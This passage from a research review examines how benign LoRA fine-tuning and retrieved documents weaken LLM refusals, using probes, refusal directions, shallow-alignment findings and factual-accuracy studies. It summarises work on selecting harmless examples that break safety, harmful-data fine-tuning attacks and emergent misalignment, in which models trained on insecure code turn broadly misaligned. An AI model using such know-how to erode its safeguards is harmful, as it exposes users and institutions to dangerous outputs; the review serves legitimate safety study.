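Benign fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. In more than half of the 48 task-style LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, the fine-tuned model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. The difference was often only one or two requests, but Gemma-3-12B fulfilled 21 of the 288 requests before fine-tuning on MedQA and between 5 and 12 afterward. Qwen3-32B also improved in all six of its task-style runs.

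These gains may come with more refusals of harmless requests. Cao and colleagues labelled only the answers to harmful requests, so a model that also began to refuse harmless ones would look just as good. For this reason, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, count both a rise in over-refusal and a fall in refusals of harmful requests as forms of safety drift. Their experiments confirm that purely harmless examples can weaken the safety of chat models.

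The more serious challenge comes from Kim and colleagues (2025), who attribute much of the loss of refusals to poor optimisation settings, which would make it avoidable. If they are right, experiments that use only one aggressive set of training settings overstate the risk for an institution that chooses its settings carefully. Fraser and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers had hardly studied how settings such as the learning rate affect safety.

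Some results support Kim and colleagues. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose once the learning rate exceeded 0.00005 and then levelled off. Its training examples were selected for being unusually damaging, so the threshold may differ for ordinary data. Cao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 in their LoRA runs, four times that threshold.

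Hawkins and colleagues varied the strength of the adapter, which depends on the ratio of α to the rank. In most of their experiments α was eight times the rank, which is unusually high, and they repeated some runs with α at twice the rank. For Gemma-3-1B trained in Portuguese, the weaker setting lowered harmful compliance on the English test from 72.0% to 36.8%, not far above the 30.2% measured before fine-tuning. For the version trained and tested in Hindi, the weaker setting made little difference. Compliance was 42.0% at the stronger setting and 43.3% at the weaker one, compared with 16.6% before fine-tuning.

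Seth and colleagues also used a cautious learning rate of 0.00002, but refusals still fell by 64.5 points in one model. They may have trained for more steps, which could have offset the lower rate.

Lowering the learning rate can also keep the adapter from learning its task. LoRA normally needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, and the tenfold difference that Cao and colleagues used is close to normal practice. A hospital that lowers the rate to protect refusals may find that the adapter has not learned its house style. Better settings can probably reduce the loss of refusals considerably, but the evidence does not show that they can prevent it in every model.

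### Which examples do the damage

Researchers have not settled why instruction-style data weaken refusals more than task-style data. One plausible reason is that harmful requests can resemble instruction-style data. A request for instructions on robbing a bank has the same form as many Alpaca instructions, and each Alpaca example trains the model to answer requests in that form directly. A maths problem looks quite different, so learning to solve it need not affect how the model responds to a request for instructions. But this explanation does not fit OLMo, which refused less after fine-tuning on GSM8K's maths problems. Qi and colleagues proposed simple forgetting as one cause, but that does not fit well either, because Cao and colleagues found that the weakened models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally.

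Training examples also differ in their effect. Each example pushes the weights in a particular direction, called its gradient. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), training on 100 of these raised harmful compliance to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random harmless examples. Such examples are hard for ordinary content filters to detect because their text is harmless.

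Removing the riskiest examples from the fine-tuning data seems to protect a model only partly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes full fine-tuning on sets of 100 harmless examples, chosen by how strongly their gradients conflicted with the model's safety training. In one comparison, harmful compliance was 83.0% with the most conflicting examples and 54.2% with the least conflicting. Even the least conflicting examples did far more damage than the random ones in the experiment by He and colleagues, so the training method or the model itself must also matter.

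Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, also found that training examples contribute unequally to the loss of safety. They tracked Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 Dolly examples, using a safety score computed by another model. The score fell from about 5 to 4 while the weights were changing fastest, then fell below 1 after the changes had slowed. In Cao and colleagues' runs, most of the damage came early. Because the timing varies, a safety test partway through training can't replace a test of the finished adapter.

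According to *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), harmless data can weaken refusals when it trains a model to answer questions it would otherwise have refused. A hospital could do this unintentionally by fine-tuning a model on staff replies that state drug doses. If the original model refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of morphine, those replies correct that over-refusal, as the hospital wants, but they may also make the model more likely to answer someone who wants to misuse the drug.

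### When the training data contain errors

All the datasets above were meant to contain good answers. Training on bad answers can cause a different problem, known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with security flaws and found that the models became misaligned far beyond programming, including in their answers to ordinary questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with small adapters and with training data containing bad medical advice.

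Weakened refusals matter when a user asks for something harmful. A model with emergent misalignment can give a harmful answer to a harmless request, so testing it with harmful requests may not reveal the problem. The two effects also require different checks on the training data, because a dataset of correct and polite replies can weaken refusals, as Dolly does, without teaching the model to give bad advice.

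Choudhari and Singh asked their booking assistants philosophical questions from the work of Betley and colleagues, and report a different kind of failure. The assistants often drifted back to the subject of bookings, and those trained on personal data revealed customers' details in unrelated answers.

Institutional records usually contain errors. A hospital's old replies may recommend a dose that later guidelines lowered, or repeat a colleague's mistake. The experiments on emergent misalignment used data chosen for its bad answers, whereas a hospital's errors are scattered among many correct answers. Emergent misalignment would therefore probably be weaker in a hospital's model. The adapter could still learn the outdated dose, and deleting the old guideline from the corpus would not remove that dose from the weights.

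## What changes inside the model when refusals weaken

A fine-tuned model that answers harmful requests more often may have lost the ability to tell them from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart but refuse less often. The repair depends on which has happened, because a model that can still tell them apart needs only to act on the distinction, not relearn it. A refusal rate cannot separate the two cases, so researchers have examined the numbers a model computes as it reads a request. Most of the evidence suggests that a model fine-tuned on harmless data still makes the distinction.

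### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state also depends on the tokens before it, so the state at the end of a request can reflect the whole request. The last layer's hidden state for the final input token determines the probability of each possible first token of the answer.

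A linear probe tests whether hidden states contain a particular piece of information. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on requests they have labelled harmful or harmless. If the probe then sorts new requests correctly, the hidden states contain the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The weights also define a direction in which moving a hidden state raises the total.

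### One direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction in the hidden states that largely controls refusal. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

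Refusal may depend mostly on one direction, which would help explain how a small adapter could have a large effect. A rank-1 LoRA correction can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to a matrix's output, but that could be enough to weaken refusal.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found families of directions, arranged in a cone, that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal separately, in the tokens after it. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

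Training on harmful data can shift a model's refusal directions. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. Hidden states for harmful requests moved away from the original refusal directions, the directions shifted, and the model complied with harmful requests more often. Training on such examples amounts to a deliberate attack, so the result does not show how fine-tuning on a hospital's own records would affect refusals.

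### Safety in the first few words

Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model could therefore look safe even if it had learned little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

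Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that chat and pretrained models gave to each token of a harmful answer, and found large differences on the first few tokens and much smaller ones on later tokens. Training methods may explain this. People who write sample answers for training almost never start to help with something harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal receives almost no penalty for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

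If a model's safety depends on the opening words of its reply, fine-tuning can undo it by changing only those words, and every training example teaches the model how to begin. Training the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Harmless examples that open directly with an answer could plausibly have a similar, weaker effect, but this measurement did not include any.

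Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training, and the advantage persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models also represent harm internally deep into an answer. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn produced a hidden state that clearly showed whether the text so far was harmful. The hidden states of the answer's own tokens showed this much less clearly. A model can thus hold this information while it continues to write the harmful answer.

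### A small part of the weights

Safety may also depend on a small fraction of a model's weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wei and colleagues (2024) destroyed a model's safety by removing a particular 3% of its weights, whereas removing a random 3% had almost no effect. A small update could do great damage to safety if it changed those particular weights.

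It is less obvious why training on harmless data would affect the directions in weight space that safety depends on. Suppose there are 1,000 of these among the 8 billion directions in which a model's weights can move. A random update would have only about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those 1,000 directions. Fine-tuning updates are not random, but we might expect an update for an unrelated task to miss them too.

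Springer and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If *g* is the gradient of the fine-tuning task at the start and *H* describes how that gradient changes as the weights move, then after a short training time *t* the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + ½t²·Hg

If *g* has almost no component in the safety-relevant directions, the term −t·g does almost no damage. But the gradient changes direction as the weights change, so *Hg* can have a component in those directions. Movement along them then grows with t². The damage grows with the square of the movement, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

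The proof assumes that this turn toward the safety-relevant directions occurs, and it covers only early training. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, the median rise in harmful compliance doubled between steps 25 and 50, rather than increasing sixteenfold. The comparison is loose, because the theory describes the probability of ideal answers, not compliance, and the early period it covers may have ended before step 25.

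Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. As the theory predicts, the weights that affected safe answers had a few dominant directions. With full fine-tuning, updates from more damaging datasets generally overlapped more with those directions, except for one damaging set of Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the overlap was not clearly related to how damaging the dataset was. The researchers suspect this is because LoRA adds strong new directions to a matrix. They did not measure how the gradient turns, because that takes too much computation, so the theory remains largely untested for LoRA.

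The safety-relevant directions also seem to affect more than safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, examined five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They identified the main directions in which the weights had changed between the pretrained and the chat model, then fine-tuned the chat model on either maths problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the fine-tuning update in those directions preserved more of both the new maths skill and the new harmfulness than keeping an equally large random part.

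They also trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data. Removing the safety-related directions from that update reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour, which would explain why ordinary training disturbs safety. This is a problem for repairs that try to block such directions.

### Reading 138 fine-tuned models

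Cao and colleagues tested directly whether fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests. They collected 720 harmful and 720 harmless requests, used 432 of each to fit linear probes on the original models, and kept the other 288 of each for testing. They fitted a separate probe for every layer at two positions in the input:

- The request's last token, where the model has read everything the user asks.
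- The chat template's last token. The template is fixed text that the software adds after the request to open the assistant's turn, and from its last token the model computes the first token of its answer.

They then froze the probes and applied them to the 138 fine-tuned models. This tested whether the original model's way of representing harm still worked, whereas a probe retrained on each model could find the distinction even if it had moved to a different direction.

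One measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ranking can stay perfect while the two groups move closer together, so the researchers also measured the distance between them:

separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of scores

They divided each fine-tuned model's separation by the original model's, so 1 means no change. The table gives median results for the 84 models whose refusals weakened (harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points) and for the models whose refusals held. The first row is the main result, and the other rows are checks on it.

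| Probe | Request's last token: weakened | Held | Template's last token: weakened | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, main test | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Fitted anew to each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen, for request length instead of harm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

In the main test, harmful and harmless requests remained distinguishable at the request's last token in all 138 models. The AUROC was never below 0.9987, even in a version of Ministral-8B that fulfilled 91.7% of the harmful requests. This counts against forgetting as the main cause of weakened refusals, at least if forgetting means losing this distinction.

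At the template's last token, the harmful requests moved toward the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. Where refusals had weakened, the gap between the two averages shrank to a median of 53% of its original size, and the scores became more spread out. The AUROC was still at least 0.981, so the probe ranked nearly all requests correctly. But with the original threshold, it missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

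The fine-tuned models that lost more of their refusals also tended to lose more of the separation. Across all of them, the Spearman rank correlation between the rise in harmful compliance and the remaining separation was −0.87, where −1 would mean that a larger rise always came with less remaining separation.

The pattern also appears in individual requests. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request scores 0 and its average harmful request scores 1, a request about robbing a bank scored 1.02 in Llama at the template's last token. It scored 0.52 after training on Alpaca, when the model complied, and 1.01 after training on maths problems, when the model still refused. Lower scores tend to accompany compliance, but there are exceptions. A request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30 after Alpaca training, and the model still declined it.

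DeepSeek's reasoning model also fits the pattern, although its answers before and after training were not comparable. Separation at the request stayed at 1.01 to 1.04 times its original value in all 15 fine-tuned versions. At the template's last token, it fell to between 0.60 and 0.70 times its original value after training on instruction-style data.

### Why "decodable" does not mean "used"

The probe shows that researchers can decode harmfulness from the hidden states, but not that the model uses that information when it answers. The same method can decode whether a request is longer than average, which may have nothing to do with refusal. The change at the template's last token may cause the weaker refusals or only accompany them. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the remaining separation had fallen to a median of 0.50 by step 25, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance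 had made less than half of its eventual rise. This order is consistent with the change causing the weaker refusals, but Cao and colleagues did not test this by altering the hidden states.

Some change at this position is normal because fine-tuning trains the model to begin its answers differently, and the probe for request length also lost separation there. The harm probe's loss of separation matched the weakening of refusals more closely. Among the versions of each of the eight original models, every version with weakened refusals kept less separation on the harm probe than every version whose refusals held.

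The near-perfect AUROC also overstates the result at the request's last token. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the probes probably learned some differences between the datasets as well as harm. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and at the request's last token they flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones.

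The information about harmfulness that survives fine-tuning may also have little to do with safety training. Cao and colleagues cite work that decoded harmfulness in pretrained models, even though these models readily answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning may therefore leave intact a general understanding of what a request is about, while damaging the link to refusal that safety training added.

The probe results are compatible with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping hidden states. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions in which hidden states vary most. Two groups can vary in mostly the same ways and still differ consistently along one minor direction, which a probe can detect. They also took the hidden states from the last token the model generated rather than from the end of the request.

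### Between the request and the first word

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that a model's late layers route its representation of a harmful request to a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning disturbs this route. The researchers measured how strongly small changes to each weight matrix would affect refusals and answers to science questions. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the sensitivity of refusals to changes in one MLP matrix in the last layer had risen 11.2-fold, while that of science answers had risen only 1.2-fold.

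They also converted the hidden state after each layer into scores for possible first words of the response. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the scores for words that begin a helpful answer rose earlier and ended higher. This is consistent with the probe results: the tendency to refuse remained, but a stronger tendency to answer outweighed it.

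Their other evidence is less convincing. Copying the last layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. But that hidden state almost completely determines the first word, so copying it would restore nearly any first word, wherever the damage was. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusals diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. Their adapters changed only attention matrices, so refusals can weaken without direct changes to the late MLP weights.

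Forcing one fine-tuned model to begin its responses with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered its compliance with harmful requests from 59.6% to 2.1%. The researchers took this as a sign that the safety-relevant representations survive fine-tuning. But a similar opening also made a pretrained Llama-2 look safe, so the ability to continue a refusal may come from pretraining.

Fine-tuning weakens refusals more when its gradients conflict with safety training, but this conflict is not necessary. Fine-tuning on even the 100 least conflicting Alpaca examples raised harmful compliance to more than 52% in all six comparisons.

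LoRA protected refusals at first, but less so as training continued. After 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 75.4% of harmful requests with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the figures were 71.2% and 44.8%. The researchers suggest that LoRA limits how much each update can disturb the internal process that leads to refusal, but that the disturbances accumulate.

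### What retrieved text does inside the model

None of these studies measured how retrieved passages change the hidden states behind a refusal. The retrieval experiments described earlier recorded only answers, and the hidden-state experiments used requests without documents. A passage might lead the model to represent the request as less harmful. Or it might leave that representation intact and weaken only the step from it to refusal, as harmless fine-tuning seems to do. Cao and colleagues cite attacks of both kinds, so both are plausible.

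A third possibility is that safety training is shallow and mainly affects how a response opens. If so, an instruction to answer from the documents could weaken refusals just by making an opening such as "According to the guideline" more likely than "I cannot". Researchers could compare these explanations by reading probes at the end of the request and just before the answer, with and without retrieved passages. They would first have to check that probes fitted on short requests still work on much longer inputs.

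Some simple algebra shows why tests of retrieval and LoRA in isolation may not predict their joint effect. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, split the effect of fine-tuning on a layer into changes in its weights and changes in the hidden state it receives, as the basis for a repair. If *W* is the original weight matrix, *h* the original hidden state and Δ a change, the matrix's output changes by

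WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh

Retrieval alone does not change the weights, so only WΔh remains. Adding an adapter brings in the other two terms. The last one, ΔWΔh, is the adapter's effect on the change that the documents caused, and a hospital will miss it if it tests the adapter and the documents only separately. Peng and colleagues drop this term because it is negligible when both changes are small, but the change caused by several pages of retrieved guidelines may not be small.

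## How LoRA changes factual accuracy, alone and with retrieval

Fine-tuning is much better at teaching a model style than facts. When a hospital trains an adapter on its staff's past replies, those replies share a tone, a length and a way of closing, so every example pushes the weights in a similar direction. The maximum dose of a rarely used drug may appear in only two replies out of thousands, so training does little to teach it. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes a widely held view that models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to express it.

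A model can still learn new facts if it is trained for long enough, but it may then give false answers to questions it used to get right.

### New facts can damage old ones

Most later work on this problem builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model from 2023, on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they collected 170 of its answers to each question, using ten prompts. If none was correct, they counted the fact as unknown. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

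The model learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and its test accuracy had fallen. The researchers summarised the relationship, in percentage points, as

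accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)

If half the facts in a training set are known to the model and half are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy also fell 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of training.

Training only on unknown facts did much more damage. Accuracy on facts that the original PaLM had reliably known fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after full training. Accuracy also fell on types of questions that were absent from the training data.

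Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer open models. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested them on other facts known before training. With Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on these other facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. Without the new facts in the training set, accuracy ended at 96%. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the new facts lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points, and by 18 to 19 points on facts that were less firmly known before training.

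Those figures come from full fine-tuning. LoRA did somewhat better in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. At its best rank, 64, it learned as many of the new facts (95%) and kept 83% accuracy on the old ones, which was still about 10 points below the peak.

The loss was smaller with ordinary training data. The same small Qwen model's accuracy on facts it had known fell from 82.0% to 79.5% after training on 15,000 Alpaca examples. General instructions contain fewer new facts than a dataset built so that half its facts are new to the model. A hospital's replies probably fall between the two.

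Much of the damage seems to come from new facts resembling old ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Learning a million facts about the plausibly named places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for the places with codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a lack of storage space is unlikely to explain the difference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more likely even in contexts where they are irrelevant. If medical facts behave the same way, training on new guidelines would be relatively damaging, because they mostly concern drugs and conditions the model already knows.

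Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss in accuracy from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned 93% of the new facts. An institution that only wants to teach style can more simply leave unfamiliar facts out of the training data or stop training early.

### Losing the habit of admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning can also make a model answer questions it should decline. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on question-answering datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then asked it questions that have no answer. The model became much more likely to invent answers. After training on medical exam questions, it declined questions about non-existent things only 21 percentage points more often than answerable ones. Their main results table has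 no row for the original model, so it is hard to judge how much fine-tuning reduced this difference.

The fine-tuned model still seemed to hold the information needed to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, because linear probes fitted to the original model's hidden states could still separate the two after fine-tuning. Only 60 steps of training on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of the habit. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern for harmful requests, and the same caution about probes applies here.

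If every question in the training set has an answer, the model learns to always give one. A training set of hospital replies is likely to have this flaw, because nurses who do not know an answer usually look it up before replying.

Gekhman and colleagues tested a remedy, replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%, which a hospital would probably accept.

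### Adapters for healthcare, law and finance

The studies above used trivia or general instructions for most of their training. Paramkusham used data from three fields in which institutions deploy models, though his models were very small. He trained the healthcare adapters on 9,502 medical exam and research questions, the legal ones on 15,000 questions about court rulings and contracts, and the financial ones on 15,000 examples of financial advice and sentiment labelling. He did 216 runs, covering every combination of three models, three fields, two versions of the data, four training methods and three random seeds. Of these, 54 used plain LoRA fine-tuning, and the rest tested ways to preserve safety.

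He measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a list of 817 questions that language models often answer fluently but falsely. In the version he used, the model assigns probabilities to a list of true and false answers. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of that probability that goes to the true ones. The table gives the original score and the change after plain LoRA training on the unaltered data.

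| Model | Original score | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | −0.007 | −0.004 | −0.020 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | −0.069 | −0.008 | −0.056 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | −0.026 | +0.022 | +0.021 |

Gemma started with the highest score and lost the most, about 13% of its score in healthcare and 11% in finance. Llama's gains were small, at about 0.02, which is only around twice the typical variation between seeds. They are probably real, because they appeared again with the altered training data.

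Training on the altered data, which contained misleading statements and shuffled answer options, changed the scores by no more than 0.01. The alterations left the correct answer in place in most examples, so the models were still learning to give right answers. The small change therefore does not mean that errors in training data are harmless.

Truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests did not always change in the same direction. After legal training, Llama's TruthfulQA score rose, but the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse also rose, from 8.5% to 10.2%. After healthcare training, Gemma got worse on both measures, failing to refuse 11.8% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%.

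A large drop in a model's TruthfulQA score is a useful warning to a hospital or bank that training has disturbed the model's general behavior, but the test shows little else about how the model would perform in their work. Its questions concern common false beliefs, so a model could score well and still give the wrong dose or misstate a lending rule. Llama's higher score after legal training is not evidence that it learned any law. The test is also multiple choice, so it does not measure whether the model would abstain or invent details when writing its own answers. An institution needs test questions based on its own current documents, including some that the documents do not answer.

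### Supplying facts through documents or through weights

Retrieval can supply a fact that appears in just one passage, and staff can check that passage. PaLM 2-S needed far more than ten training passes to learn most of its new facts, and a fact stored in the weights comes with no source. These are strong reasons to keep changeable facts in the retrieval corpus.

One widely used comparison nevertheless appears to favour fine-tuning. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B on yes-or-no medical questions (PubMed), questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) and three sets of programming tasks that require the right call to a software library. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the "fine-tuned" rows, the model had trained on questions and answers without documents. RAFT is also the name of the paper's own training method.

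| System | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Original with documents | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuned, with documents | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT, with documents | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Fine-tuning beat retrieval on all five, but the near-zero scores are a reason to doubt this result. The researchers attribute the original model's poor results to an answering style that did not match the reference answers, so much of the gain from fine-tuning may be in style rather than accuracy. At Hokkaido's hospital, documents alone greatly improved the answers of a much stronger model.

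The fourth row, in which the fine-tuned model is given documents, matters more for an institution that combines the two methods. The documents lowered the model's score on four of the five datasets, including by 26 points on TensorFlow Hub. Training on questions and answers without documents seems to have made the model worse at using them. In one example, the model was asked to name a screenwriter and gave the title of one of his films, although his name was in the documents.

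### Training a model to read retrieved passages

RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning) trains a model on questions that each come with several passages. In a chosen share of the examples, one passage contains the answer and the others are distractors, while in the rest all the passages are distractors. The model learns to write out its reasoning, quote the relevant passage and then answer. The best share of examples with the correct passage varied from 40% to 100% between datasets, and *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025) treats the equivalent share as a setting to tune.

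In the original RAFT recipe, the training examples without the correct passage still contain the right answer, which Zhang and colleagues say compels the model to memorise it. That may raise accuracy, but it also trains the model to answer from memory when its documents lack the answer, which a hospital wants to prevent. Other researchers use the same recipe but replace the answer in these examples with a statement that the documents do not settle the question. An adapter described as "trained with RAFT" may therefore have been trained to do either.

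The second version appears in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues tested compact models on the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's financial centre. They first improved the search, which raised the share of relevant passages found in the top ten results from 25.6% to 77.4%. They then trained QLoRA adapters on only 150 to 200 examples, for which GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The correct passage was missing from 30% of the examples.

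Their measure, RePASs, compares an answer with the retrieved passages. It has a score for how well the passages support the answer, one for how far the answer contradicts them, and the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers:

RePASs = (support − contradiction + coverage + 1) ÷ 3

The table shows each model with documents, before and after RAFT training.

| Model | Support | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
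|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.894 → 0.926 | 0.189 → 0.157 | 0.301 → 0.409 | 0.668 → 0.725 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.944 → 0.877 | 0.256 → 0.134 | 0.332 → 0.397 | 0.673 → 0.713 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.935 → 0.934 | 0.317 → 0.212 | 0.167 → 0.277 | 0.594 → 0.666 |

All three models improved overall, but even the adapted Qwen left out about 59% of the obligations in its passages. Some of those may have been irrelevant to the question. Qwen also reached 0.725 without fine-tuning when its prompt included three worked examples, but the same examples made Teuken and Gemma-2 worse. Two other models could not be adapted reliably.

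A control test weakens the case that the adapters made answers more faithful. Deußer and colleagues ran the unadapted Qwen without any passages, then scored its answers against the passages it had not been given. Its RePASs score was 0.657, almost the same as its 0.668 with passages. The answers without passages misstated obligations and cited nothing, but they were vague, and vague statements seldom contradict a rulebook. The low contradiction score made up for most of the lost coverage, so RePASs cannot establish that an answer came from the documents. The study reports neither a rate of correct answers nor an abstention rate, so it does not show whether the models learned to abstain as they were trained to.

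The gains also depended on the kind of document. On Australian court rulings, the same adapters lowered Qwen's score from 0.642 to 0.581 and Gemma's from 0.477 to 0.453, but raised Teuken's from 0.559 to 0.586. Gemma's answers covered 1.3% of the obligations in the passages. It had apparently learned to write short answers suited to a rulebook. A bank that adds a new kind of document to its corpus could see a similar drop in scores even if it left the adapter unchanged.

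*AutoRAG-LoRA* (Dwivedi and Mishra, 2025) describes another way to keep an adapted model's answers close to its documents. A classifier flags answers that the documents probably do not support, and further training moves the adapted model's output toward what the unadapted model would write from the same documents. This assumes that the unadapted model stays faithful to the documents, which it often does not when they lack the answer.

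### Refusals when both methods are active

Studies that measure refusals with both retrieval and a LoRA adapter active are hard to find. An and colleagues, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser, gave documents to models they had not fine-tuned, while Cao and colleagues and Paramkusham tested adapters without documents. Adding the two effects together can give badly wrong predictions, as accuracy figures from the RAFT study show. On TensorFlow Hub, documents alone added 43 points and fine-tuning alone added 87, which would make 130%, but the actual score with both was 60%. On PubMed, the separate gains add up to 62%, but the actual score was 72%.

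Refusals could behave just as unpredictably. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a request exceeds its tendency to answer by 3 units, and retrieved text and an adapter each reduce that margin by 2. An institution that tests each one alone would see the model refuse, but the model would comply when both are present. The combined effect could also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because the documents and the adapter may make the model answer many of the same requests. Not every adapter weakens refusals. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on tasks with checkable answers, only the smallest Llama model became more harmful on average.

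An adapter trained to read documents could make a model refuse harmful requests more often or less often. RAFT trains a model on hundreds of examples of answering from sources, and An and colleagues suspect that safety training is weakest for this kind of request. If none of the examples pairs a harmful question with a refusal, the training may make the model more likely to answer whatever the documents cover. If the examples also teach the model to stop when the documents lack the answer, it may add fewer harmful details from memory. To find out which happens, an institution would have to test the same harmful requests on the original model, the model with documents, the model with the adapter, and the model with both.

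## How safety is measured after adaptation, and where the measurements fail

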